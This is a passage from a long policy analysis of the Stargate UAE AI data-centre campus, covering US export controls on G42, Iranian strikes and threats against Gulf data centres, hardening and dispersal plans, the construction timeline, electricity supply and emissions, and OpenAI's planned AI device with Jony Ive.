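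BIS is the agency with the legal duty to check. It promised in November 2025 to monitor G42's compliance "on an ongoing basis", and it keeps an export control officer in the UAE. But on 15 July 2026, a day after the new rule came out, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported that the head of the agency had called its enforcement understaffed. An understaffed agency will find it easier to confirm that a few large sites still have their chips than to investigate who owns each of a cloud provider's customers.

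### Objections to the July rule

The new rule removes a step at which officials could object. Before July, a company had to apply for a licence to send chips to G42, and departments that disagreed could argue over it. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there will be no more opportunity for that debate. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods the rule covers.

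Licences also gave Washington a way to attach conditions. The November 2025 approval came with security and reporting requirements, but the July rule doesn't repeat them for new licence-free shipments. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, said the safeguards would stay and the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He may be right, since G42 has a strong reason to behave well before April 2027, but the safeguards would then depend more on the company's interests and less on legal conditions.

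Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also cited the World Liberty deal, objected that the administration was freeing G42 from licensing despite reported concerns about technology reaching China.

The administration replies that the UAE has earned the change, and in the rule it praises the country's export controls and its help in the war against Iran. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the decision was "one of the most significant achievements of the administration". The UAE's help in the war is good evidence that it is a military ally, but we can learn little from it about whether a cloud company can spot a customer with a hidden Chinese owner.

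### Selling chips under conditions

Some people would sell chips to the UAE under strict conditions, a middle position between refusing sales and exempting them from licensing. This was roughly the Biden administration's approach. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes the theory behind it, that countries will accept demanding licence terms to get American technology because China can't offer a comparable package at scale.

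Others want tougher conditions. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), wrote after the missile story that the US government should require strict physical and digital safeguards before expanding exports. In FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), he also called for a deeper intelligence review and said Washington should consider suspending further transfers to the UAE in the meantime. He acknowledged that the story was unconfirmed.

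The conditions would have to cover more than the location of the chips to deal with all the dangers. Operators would need to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, and OpenAI would need to show that it could protect its model weights from data centre staff as well as hackers. Inspectors would need the right to make unannounced visits.

Conditions work only if Washington can punish a breach. It can stop the next delivery, and that threat should work for years because AI chips become outdated quickly and the campus is far from full. The April 2027 deadline preserves some of this leverage over G42. It would improve security more if BIS told the company which safeguards it had to prove by then, instead of asking it to become American without explaining what that means.

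## Can the site be protected from attack?

The "strong security guarantees" that Howard Lutnick praised in May 2025 were meant to keep American technology out of the wrong hands. Physical attack seemed a smaller worry at the time. Daniel Benaim, a State Department official under President Biden, told Reuters that the Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens. Their record gave investors some reason to believe this. Soliman (2026) notes in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that investment had held up or grown after the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and isolated attacks by Iran and its allies. Data centres also counted as civilian property, which armies had mostly left alone.

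Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, was among those who opposed the plans before the war. He argued mainly that the US would come to depend on other countries for something critical to its economy and security. An attack is only one of the ways that dependence could harm the US. Semafor's *Iran targets Gulf's tech infrastructure* (2026) described the technology companies as confronting the region's risks "belatedly".

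### Iran's strikes and threats in 2026

The war began in February 2026, when the US and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at neighbouring countries that host American forces. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the attacks disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than 24 hours.

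Amazon's repairs have taken far longer. In September it still had not restored its cloud services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). It was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE. In Bahrain it could no longer recover data that customers hadn't moved before the service went down, and it promised its next update in early 2027.

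Bahrain had suffered further attacks by then. A second Amazon site there was damaged in April. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced another strike on Amazon's Bahrain facilities, The New Arab reported in *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). Satellite images later showed damage to two data centres, according to the Bloomberg story *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues.

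Iran has also threatened the Abu Dhabi project directly. In late March the Guards named G42 among 18 companies they might attack. On 3 April an Iranian military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video with satellite imagery of Stargate UAE and the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Tom's Hardware reported that he threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of American and Israeli facilities. Small Wars Journal explains that the threat was conditional on President Trump carrying out his own threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

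A ceasefire in June soon collapsed. The US has since blockaded Iran's ports and carried out occasional strikes, and the two sides have not agreed on new terms. On 12 October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned in an interview that Iran would respond to a new attack by targeting American technology across the region, including data centres and AI sites. Iran's state broadcaster published the interview as *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (Press TV, 2026). The UAE is giving OpenAI's project money, land and energy, and later in October the speaker of Iran's parliament told governments, funds and firms in the region not to give any of these to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies.

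CNN's *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’* reports that Rezaei went further in late November and threatened the data centres that American companies are building in the region, so Stargate UAE could be a target before it opens. Nobody had reported an attack on the site by early December. Rezaei's threat isn't an order to attack, since the supreme leader makes the final decision, according to Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*.

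He also predicted that such attacks would cause an American crisis worse than that of 1929, which is very unlikely. Analysts told CNN they expected serious damage in the Gulf but not in the US, according to a Czech summary, EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán*. OpenAI plans to have far more computing power in the US than in Abu Dhabi.

### What Reuters reported about the redesign

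On 11 September 2026 Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plan for the 5 GW campus. Its six sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives who knew about the discussions. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Emirati officials had started the review soon after Iran's first attacks.

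Two people also confirmed that the current site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. Its location had not been public. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. A data centre there might benefit from the base's air defences, but missiles aimed at the base and falling debris could also hit it, much as debris hit the Amazon site in Bahrain.

The officials are considering several kinds of protection:

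- They may build some facilities underground. Those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, could go inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but there are mountains in the northern and north-eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah.
- Three sources said the redesign includes interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their electronics.
- Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and additional backup systems for power and cooling.

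An industry executive and another person who had been briefed said that the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, should go ahead with some changes to protect it from air attack. OpenAI's part of the project would stay on one site near a military target, while the other 4 GW moved elsewhere. The title of Stan (2026), *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, gives the opposite impression, because $30 billion is the price of the part that would stay. Mehr News Agency's *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, an Iranian article about the threat to the region's AI sites, also notes, more menacingly, that the UAE can't move what it has already built.

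G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience, without confirming or denying the redesign. OpenAI said it was making good progress with the UAE on infrastructure and on getting people to use AI. Reuters couldn't determine how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect the cost and schedule. In late October, EnterpriseAM still described the plan as unfinished.

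The review seems to be part of a wider change in how the UAE builds. According to *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026), Dubai may also put parts of its new main airport underground.

### What dispersal would gain and lose

A campus of 26 square kilometres is too spread out for a single drone to destroy, but its buildings are vulnerable through the equipment they share. In *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, Zabelin (2026) explains that losing a transformer, a cooling system or a fibre connection can shut down a data centre even if the servers survive. Replacing a high-voltage transformer or specialised cooling equipment can take months. Some of the most important equipment, such as substations and cable landing stations, is often outside the guarded area.

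If the UAE split the remaining 4 GW into eight sites of 500 MW, each with its own connections, an Iranian attack that shut one down would remove an eighth of that capacity. But each site would need its own grid connection, cooling system, backup generators, roads, guards and technicians. The sites could still fail together if they all drew power from the same few power stations.

Dispersal would also make the capacity less useful for training large models. In training, thousands of chips work on different parts of the data and regularly combine their results before they continue. If a model has a trillion parameters, and the update to each takes two bytes, a site may have to exchange two terabytes at a time. A one-terabit-per-second connection would need 16 seconds for each exchange, and a training run involves many thousands of them. Chips in the same building can share the traffic among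 many short, fast links.

Engineers can train a model across several sites by laying more fibre, compressing the updates or letting each site work longer between exchanges, but these methods cost money or make the chips less efficient. The loss is much smaller when a data centre answers users' questions, because one server or a small group of servers can handle each question without waiting for another city. A dispersed campus would therefore be better for running a chatbot or a government service than for training OpenAI's next model.

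A network of sites would also help keep data safe. The customers in Bahrain who lost data had no usable copy elsewhere. The usual remedy is to keep a copy abroad, but governments that insist on keeping their data at home can't easily do that. Several well-separated sites inside the UAE would let them store more than one copy without sending any out of the country, although a large enough war could threaten every site.

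### Can air defences stop the drones?

Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, thinks defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible". He reports that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May. Of these, 150 missiles and 253 drones got through, so about 93% of the missiles and 95% of the drones did not.

That is an impressive rate for a country trying to limit its total losses, but it's less comforting for the owner of one valuable building. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 14 at one target has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one through. With 45 drones, the chance is about 90%. The real odds would depend on the defences around the site, whether the drones came all at once, and whether those that got through hit anything important. Iran launched thousands of drones in about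 ten weeks, so it could clearly mount a raid of this size.

The official record may also understate the attacks. DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities had repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of drone strikes. If Soliman's figures rely on official counts, the true number of hits could be higher.

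He says the Gulf states could improve the defences by surrounding each large data centre with its own interceptors, or by strengthening the national system that already protects cities, hospitals and power stations. Protecting a few points is usually easier than protecting a whole country, but spreading the data centres across more sites makes the first option more expensive, because each site needs its own interceptors. Small, scattered sites might have to go without them and rely on being less tempting targets.

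Even a well-defended site depends on equipment beyond its fence. Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) reports that Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the Emirati government's head of cyber security, told a conference in November that protection has to extend to substations, cable routes and undersea links.

### The cost of hardening

The only published estimate is that hardening adds 5 to 7% to the price of a data centre. It comes from Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells ballistic and blast-proof panels. Fattah and colleagues give perimeter walls and protection for servers as examples of what the estimate covers. The company knows what such products cost, but it also has a reason to make the total look affordable.

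The percentage comes to between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion if applied to the $30 billion price of Stargate UAE. But the price of walls and panels may depend only on the cost of constructing the buildings they protect, excluding the computers. Zabelin gives an average construction cost of $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, or $10.7 billion for a gigawatt. On that basis, hardening would cost between $535 million and $750 million.

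Neither sum seems to include the most expensive measures in the UAE's redesign, which are interceptors, underground halls, duplicate power and cooling systems, and additional connections for dispersed sites. Insurance, which has become much more expensive in the Gulf since the war began, would also be extra. Semafor reported that building a new data centre underground in the US costs more than $2,000 per square foot (about $21,500 per square metre). There is no comparable figure for the UAE, where the price would depend heavily on the rock and on whether the builders could use existing tunnels.

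Cheaper protection is available too. EnterpriseAM mentions jamming equipment and nets that catch drones, and suggests keeping spare parts on hand so that a damaged site can reopen sooner. Spares may be especially good value because a new transformer can take a long time to arrive. Nets and panels would probably do much more against a small drone than against a ballistic missile. G42 has announced that it will harden its facilities but hasn't said how.

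Winter-Levy told EnterpriseAM that protection is expensive and makes it less certain that a data centre in the Gulf will be profitable. A government that sees the campus as a national project might accept even a high cost, but it would be harder to recover that cost from customers.

### Will Western companies hold back?

Soliman argues that the war hasn't changed the Gulf's advantages in capital, energy and location. He compares the region with Taiwan, which built the world's most important chip industry under decades of threats from China.

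The comparison with Taiwan is limited because China has threatened Taiwan's chip factories but never bombed them, while Iran has hit data centres in the Gulf several times. Taiwan's chipmakers also developed there, whereas an American cloud company can put its next data centre in Texas or Spain. Soliman recognises part of this problem. He accepts that American companies answer to shareholders and can tolerate less risk than a Gulf government, but he expects Gulf money to reduce the difference by paying for much of the construction.

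His article also dates from May, before the ceasefire failed and Iran hit Bahrain again. Sebastian Sons, a researcher at the German think tank CARPO, was similarly optimistic in June, when he told DW that the UAE had a record of reinventing itself after crises. He thought lasting damage would follow only if the conflict lasted a long time and the UAE couldn't adapt. A long conflict looks more likely now than it did then.

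Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, expects the big cloud companies to spread their risk across more countries. He told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from these companies, the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the Middle East, says several international developers have told him that their boards have become more cautious about new investment there. He thinks the war is one reason, but not necessarily the main one, because developers are also waiting to see whether Gulf data centres can attract enough customers.

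So far, companies have mostly continued with what they had already promised. Gok and other analysts told EnterpriseAM that the war had not broadly halted the more than $100 billion of AI construction in the Gulf. Khazna, the G42 company building the campus, says customer demand hasn't slowed. OpenAI signed its four new agreements in Abu Dhabi in November, when Iran's threats were still recent, but they cover the use of AI and don't commit the company to more computing power there.

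New commitments are a better test of confidence, and they have been modest for the size of the market. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, of which only $2 billion was new. Amazon plans to make up to 50 MW available in Saudi Arabia by 2028, which is 1% of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data-centre operators in the region, says that some international investors are carrying on almost as before while others are waiting, and that local investors are undeterred.

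## How much has been built, and is there power for the rest?

By early December 2026, none of the partners had announced that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE was running, although Khazna had promised it by the end of the year. There is little public evidence of work on the remaining 800 MW, and the other 4 GW of the campus has no published schedule. The UAE is building enough new electricity supply for the first gigawatt, so power shouldn't delay it, but the full campus would need far more.

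### The first 200 MW

Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to June 2025. By October Khazna had bought all the equipment with long delivery times, and the first mechanical systems had reached the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). In December more than 5,000 people were working there and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete for the first phase (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). An AFP report from the same month, Al Attar's *Oil-rich UAE turns to AI to grease economy* (2025), describes cranes and "long, low buildings" taking shape.

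The chips came later. Ambassador Al Otaiba announced the first batch in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), but didn't say how many chips it contained or whether they had been installed.

The opening date has moved forwards and back again:

| Date of statement | Who made it | Target for the first 200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI | During 2026 |
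| October 2025 | Talal Al Kaissi, G42 | End of 2026 |
| December 2025 | Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the state fund Mubadala | Third quarter of 2026 |
| May 2026 | Yousef Al Otaiba | "Very soon" |
| September 2026 | Khazna | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

Al Kaissi's date comes from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Two articles published within a week of each other in June 2026 gave different dates. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase was expected to be operating before the end of the year, while Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article, still gave the third quarter.

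In September Khazna told Fattah and colleagues that it "remains on track" for the fourth quarter. That would meet OpenAI's original promise, but it is a quarter later than the date Al Mubarak gave. The war may have caused the delay, since the builders had to add measures to protect their workers when the fighting was at its worst, but Khazna hasn't given that as the reason.

On 18 November Epoch AI still put the site's working capacity at zero and projected that two buildings of 100 MW each would be operating on 1 December. The projection relies heavily on an image from November 2025. Epoch AI compared the two buildings with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. The Ajman data centre was running more than a year late and was due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind it at the time, but work on them was moving faster, so Epoch AI expected both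 sites to be ready at about the same time.

Khazna could also meet its target before OpenAI has any computers to use. It promised to "deliver" 200 MW, which might mean only finished buildings with power and cooling. Someone would then have to install and test about 1,400 racks of servers, and Khazna's statement doesn't cover that work.

Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user of the first phase. According to Reuters, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished one-gigawatt site could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. Gulf News reported that OpenAI models were already running in the country, but they may be at one of G42's older sites, so the report isn't evidence that Stargate UAE has opened.

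### The remaining 800 MW

Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to finish the whole cluster within three years, which would be by October 2028. The National describes five phases, presumably of 200 MW each.

Epoch AI estimates an earlier date, January 2028. It assumes that Khazna needs eight more buildings of 100 MW and that each will take about a year and a half to build, as the first two did. In the most optimistic case, work on all eight began in December 2025 and the full gigawatt would be running by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI thought Khazna was more likely to start them over several months.

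On these assumptions, Khazna would have had to start its last building by about July 2026 to finish by January 2028. Epoch AI saw no clear sign of a third building in November 2025, and neither G42 nor Khazna has since announced one. If Khazna started all eight in December 2026, it would finish around June 2028, later than Epoch AI expects but still within Al Naqbi's three years. So his target is achievable if the chips arrive and the war doesn't stop work.

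### The other 4 GW and its tenants

In May 2026 Al Otaiba said the 5 GW campus was under construction, but work had begun only on its first part. The sources who told Reuters about the redesign expect most of the remaining 4 GW to go to other sites, and Khazna can't build much of it until the government chooses those sites.

The data centre also needs customers. Of the large American cloud and AI companies, only OpenAI and Oracle have publicly signed up, and they signed just a memorandum. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were discussing capacity there in September 2025.

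A month later Semafor reported that Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm were in advanced talks to join. AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm design chips, so they may have been negotiating to supply the campus rather than rent space on it. By early December 2026, no company in either group had announced a contract for the campus.

Microsoft has signed for a 200 MW expansion with Khazna, but this doesn't fill any of the 4 GW. *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, a guide by lawyers at King & Spalding (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), lists the expansion separately from Stargate UAE. The deal does show that a large American company will buy capacity from Khazna.

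Timing may partly explain the lack of announcements. Each company needed an export licence for its chips until July 2026, and by then the government was already reconsidering the site. A company signing now would want to know where its data centre would be.

### How firmly is OpenAI committed?

OpenAI has kept the Abu Dhabi project while retreating from its British and Norwegian sites. This could mean that Abu Dhabi matters more to the company, or that its foreign plans are easy to cancel. OpenAI paused its plans in Britain because of high energy costs, which are less of a problem in the UAE.

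By April 2026 Stargate had changed from a joint venture into a series of bilateral agreements, according to Semafor, which cites the Financial Times. Each site therefore depends on its own contract, and a partner in one site has no automatic duty to pay for another.

This probably changes little for Abu Dhabi, because G42 was always going to build the site and the partners never said the American joint venture would pay for it. But it complicates the UAE's promise to invest in "U.S. Stargate infrastructure", because no single company can now take the money for every site.

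Fattah and colleagues found that OpenAI has stopped using the Stargate name for newer projects, and that the Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly dropped it for the first phase. The change in Abu Dhabi is weak evidence that OpenAI is leaving, because the company was dropping the name elsewhere too and doing so doesn't cancel a contract.

Its public statements don't help much either. When it reported "good progress" in September 2026, it didn't mention an amount of computing power, an opening date or a contract. When OpenAI said in April that Stargate was ahead of schedule and that it had to "build more compute, faster", it was talking about the American programme.

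The November agreements are much weaker evidence of a plan to use the full gigawatt than a lease with a minimum payment would be. OpenAI has published nothing for Abu Dhabi like the 20-year lease reported for its Ohio campus.

OpenAI will probably use the first phase, since the company is short of computing power and the buildings are due to be finished soon. Its commitment to the remaining 800 MW is much less certain.

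### From chips to megawatts

TrendForce estimates that the roughly 100,000 chips the first phase could run would draw just under 195 MW, or a little under 2 kW each.

The 35,000 chips that the US cleared for G42 in November 2025 would draw about 68 MW. Al Mubarak said the following month that the UAE had only a "couple of thousand" chips, so this first licence allowed a more than tenfold increase. But G42 would need more chips, or Oracle would have to bring its own, to fill the two buildings.

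A data centre needs electricity for cooling as well as for its computers. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Khazna's new data centres in the Gulf are designed to have a PUE of 1.5 or lower, according to Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi data-centre expansion accelerates*. At 1.5, a site whose computers draw 200 MW needs 300 MW from the grid.

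The partners haven't said whether their 200 MW and 1 GW figures include power for cooling. Epoch AI assumes they don't. If they do, only 133 MW of the first phase would reach the computers, enough for about 69,000 chips instead of 100,000.

### How much electricity would the campus use?

A steady load of 1 GW uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, a year. The UAE used 173 TWh in 2025, of which data centres used about 3 TWh, according to *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030*, an analysis by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie.

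Computers don't always run at full power. Training a large model keeps them busy for weeks, but demand from users rises and falls during the day. The table illustrates this with an assumed average load of 70%, because nobody has published a forecast for the site.

| Assumption | 200 MW | 1 GW | 5 GW | 5 GW as a share of UAE use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full load, no cooling | 1.75 TWh | 8.76 TWh | 43.8 TWh | 25% |
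| Full load, plus cooling at a PUE of 1.5 | 2.6 TWh | 13.1 TWh | 65.7 TWh | 38% |
| 70% load, plus cooling at a PUE of 1.5 | 1.8 TWh | 9.2 TWh | 46 TWh | 27% |
| 70% load, if the stated capacity includes cooling | 1.2 TWh | 6.1 TWh | 30.7 TWh | 18% |

Zanon compares the full campus to a quarter of the country's demand, which matches the first row. This leaves out cooling but is still a reasonable middle estimate, because using a realistic load would lower the total by about as much as including cooling would raise it.

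The first phase would add little to the UAE's total electricity use but a lot to that of its data-centre industry. At full load, its computers would use more than half as much electricity as all the UAE's data centres did in 2025, not counting the power needed to cool them.

Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to use just over 6 TWh a year by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the plans for the campus. The increase of about 3 TWh equals a steady load of roughly 350 MW. The first phase of Stargate UAE and Microsoft's 200 MW expansion could together use all of that, leaving nothing for Stargate's remaining 800 MW, which Khazna wants to finish in 2028.

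Wood Mackenzie may doubt that the industry will grow as fast as it has promised, or it may not have counted the project properly. It describes Stargate UAE as a $1.5 billion joint venture between Microsoft and G42, confusing it with Microsoft's investment in G42. Hundt and colleagues, who use the same forecast, add that if more optimistic forecasts are right, data centres could take a far larger share of electricity demand and the UAE might need more gas turbines.

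### The supply being built

Abu Dhabi has two large power projects that match the needs of the first gigawatt fairly well.

One planned power source is a solar plant with batteries at Al Wathba, meant to supply 1 GW day and night from 2027. Solar panels in the Gulf produce on average about a quarter of their maximum output, so a steady gigawatt needs more than 4 GW of panels. During the day, the panels have to meet demand and also charge the batteries, which must hold at least 14 gigawatt-hours to supply 1 GW through 14 hours of darkness and weak sun. The plant's size helps to explain its $6 billion price, reported in *UAE’s clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031* (Rahman, 2025).

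The other is a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra. It can run at night and in bad weather, so it could back up the solar plant if dust or several cloudy days left the batteries low.

Together they could supply 2 GW, and the first gigawatt of computers would need at most 1.5 GW, including cooling. The rest of the country will also need some of this power, and the solar plant isn't due until after the first 200 MW of computers. But that phase needs no more than 300 MW, and national demand averages almost 20 GW. The existing grid can probably supply that if the local lines and substations are ready.

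The full campus is much harder to supply. With cooling, 5 GW of computers would need up to 7.5 GW. The UAE's only nuclear power station, Barakah, has four reactors with a total capacity of about 5.6 GW. Barakah and the two new plants combined would only just cover the campus at full load, and Barakah's output is already in use, providing 21% of the country's electricity.

The energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, said in December 2025 that the UAE's clean capacity would exceed 22 GW by 2031. The country had 6.8 GW of renewable capacity at the end of 2024. If all the added capacity were solar, it would produce about 33 TWh a year. If the 22 GW also includes the Barakah nuclear plant, the new solar plants would produce only about 21 TWh. Either amount would more than cover the first gigawatt, but the full campus would use 46 TWh a year in the table's third case. In that case, the UAE would have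 to build more clean power than it has planned or burn more gas.

The UAE seems likely to build more gas plants. Hundt and colleagues report that EWEC, the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's electricity, may be planning one called Taweelah C. The UAE has the fuel and money for such plants, and several years before the other 4 GW could need them. Power is therefore a serious cost for the full campus, but probably not the main obstacle.

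The season matters as well as the yearly total. Air conditioning makes the UAE's electricity demand much higher in summer, which is also when data centres need the most cooling. In winter, some power stations have spare capacity that a data centre can use. The campus will be hardest to supply on hot summer evenings, when solar panels have stopped generating but homes are still using a lot of power. Al Mazrouei said the country needed more batteries to even out these differences.

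### Would the campus "minimise carbon emissions"?

The UAE Embassy said in its launch announcement that the campus would use "nuclear, solar, and gas power to minimise carbon emissions". Burning gas emits carbon, so this mix can limit the site's emissions but doesn't minimise them.

Nuclear and solar power provide about 30% of the UAE's electricity, and nearly all the rest comes from gas. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If the first gigawatt used 9.2 TWh a year from that mix, it would cause about 2.6 million tonnes of emissions a year. The full campus would cause about 13 million tonnes.

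Those figures may be too low, because Barakah can't produce much more power to meet new demand. Gas plants would have to supply most of the extra power until the country adds other sources. If gas supplied all of it, the first gigawatt would cause about 3.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year.

The best evidence for the launch claim is the Al Wathba solar project. At a steady 1 GW, it would produce 8.76 TWh a year, about 95% of what the data centre's first gigawatt would use at 70% load with cooling. If the UAE built Al Wathba only because of the data centre, the first gigawatt would add little to the country's emissions. But if it would have built the plant anyway, the solar power would have replaced gas for other customers, and the data centre would use up that saving.

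Khazna can't contract with an independent developer for new clean power, because the UAE doesn't allow it, according to Wood Mackenzie. In the US and Europe, a large technology company can sign such a contract for around 15 years, and the developer uses the guaranteed income to finance a new wind or solar farm. Data-centre companies in the UAE can put solar panels on their roofs or buy certificates, each of which represents an amount of clean electricity that someone else has produced. They can build larger projects of their own only if those projects connect directly to the data centre.

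Clean-energy rules also differ between emirates, so if the UAE spreads the other 4 GW around the country, the operators will have to deal with several schemes instead of one.

Khazna's own climate goal is much narrower than the launch claim. It wants carbon-free electricity for all its cooling by 2035, but the goal excludes the computers. At a PUE of 1.5, the computers use two-thirds of a site's electricity, so Khazna could meet its goal while running them entirely on gas power.

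Khazna is still far from running even its cooling on carbon-free power. In 2025 carbon-free sources covered 27% of the electricity used for cooling, and four-fifths of that share came from certificates. Khazna's own solar panels supplied only about 5% of the total.

The new campus will make the goal harder to reach. Khazna reported using 0.25 TWh for cooling in 2025 at the data centres it fully owns. At full load, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could add as much as 0.88 TWh a year for cooling and other overheads. If Khazna bought no more clean power than it did in 2025, the carbon-free share would fall from 27% to about 6%.

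Wood Mackenzie recommends that the UAE let data centres pay for new solar farms through long-term contracts, and that clean-power certificates record when the power was produced. A company can currently buy certificates for midday solar power and count them against electricity it uses at night, when the grid depends more on gas. Time-stamped certificates would make that mismatch visible.

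## The AI device Sam Altman and Jony Ive described

When Altman and Ive announced their plan for AI devices in May 2025, they published no description, price or firm release date. Most of the well-known claims about the first device come from a Wall Street Journal report on a private call with OpenAI's staff. By early December 2026, OpenAI had not sold a device or shown one in public.

### Public statements and the staff call

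In their letter of 21 May, Altman and Ive wrote that computers could now see, think and understand, but that people still had to use them through "traditional products and interfaces". They had been working together for two years, and their ideas had become "tangible designs", which the letter doesn't describe.

In a video released the same day, Altman said he had taken a prototype home and lived with it, and called it "the coolest piece of technology that the world will have ever seen", according to Cult of Mac's *Jony Ive, Sam Altman tease mysterious prototype as OpenAI buys io*. He and Ive also promised "a family of AI products", Wright (2025) reported in *The OpenAI deals*. A caption said they looked forward to sharing their work "next year".

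Altman gave his staff much more detail on a call that day. The Journal reviewed a recording of it, and TipRanks summarises the Journal's report. OpenAI aimed to ship 100 million AI "companions" and release the first by late 2026. The device would be pocket-sized, screenless and aware of its surroundings, and would be neither a phone nor a pair of glasses. Altman called it a "third core device", according to Cult of Mac, one people would use alongside a laptop and a phone.

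He also told staff that the plan could add $1 trillion to OpenAI's value. Device sales alone are unlikely to do that. Later reports put the price of the first device at $200 to $300, so selling 100 million would bring in $20 billion to $30 billion. The rest of the increase would have to come from subscriptions, later products or investors' expectations.

In his article for Success, Urdiales Antelo mistakenly calls the products "AGI devices" and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology "embedded in personal devices". AGI usually means a hypothetical AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work, whatever machine it ran on. Altman and Ive's letter doesn't mention AGI, and running ChatGPT on a speaker instead of a phone doesn't bring it any closer to AGI.

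### What OpenAI bought

OpenAI agreed to pay about $6.5 billion for io, entirely in its own shares. It already owned 23% of the start-up, so the rest cost it about $5 billion, according to Wright. *Sam & Jony introduce io* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, cites Reuters as reporting that io had 55 employees and that the deal valued OpenAI at $300 billion. OpenAI therefore gave up shares worth about 1.7% of the company. It could afford that, but the $6.5 billion price valued io at almost $120 million per employee when the start-up had nothing on sale.

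Ive remains at LoveFrom, his own design firm, which OpenAI did not buy, although some early headlines described the deal as OpenAI hiring him. His three co-founders at io, Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan, had also worked at Apple, and Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. The io team merged with OpenAI in July 2025, and LoveFrom took on design work across the company, including its software.

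LoveFrom designs the devices, and OpenAI's engineers have to make them work. Forlini and Herrera (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, report that the hardware group had grown to more than 400 people by July 2026 and worked across town from OpenAI's headquarters. They warn that this arrangement could lead to clashing visions and wasted effort. By February 2026, OpenAI employees had already complained that LoveFrom was secretive and slow to revise its designs, and Ive was making the final decision on almost all of them, according to a report by The Information summarised in MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).

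### Why build a new device?

Altman argues that today's computers suit people better than AI. A computer does a lot of work to draw windows and buttons for human eyes, and an AI agent then has to interpret the picture to find information it could have read directly. He called this rather senseless, according to GSMinfo's Ukrainian article *«Батько iPod» пояснив, навіщо OpenAI разом із Джоні Айвом створює гаджет*. This is a good argument for giving agents direct access to data, but software on an existing computer could provide that too.

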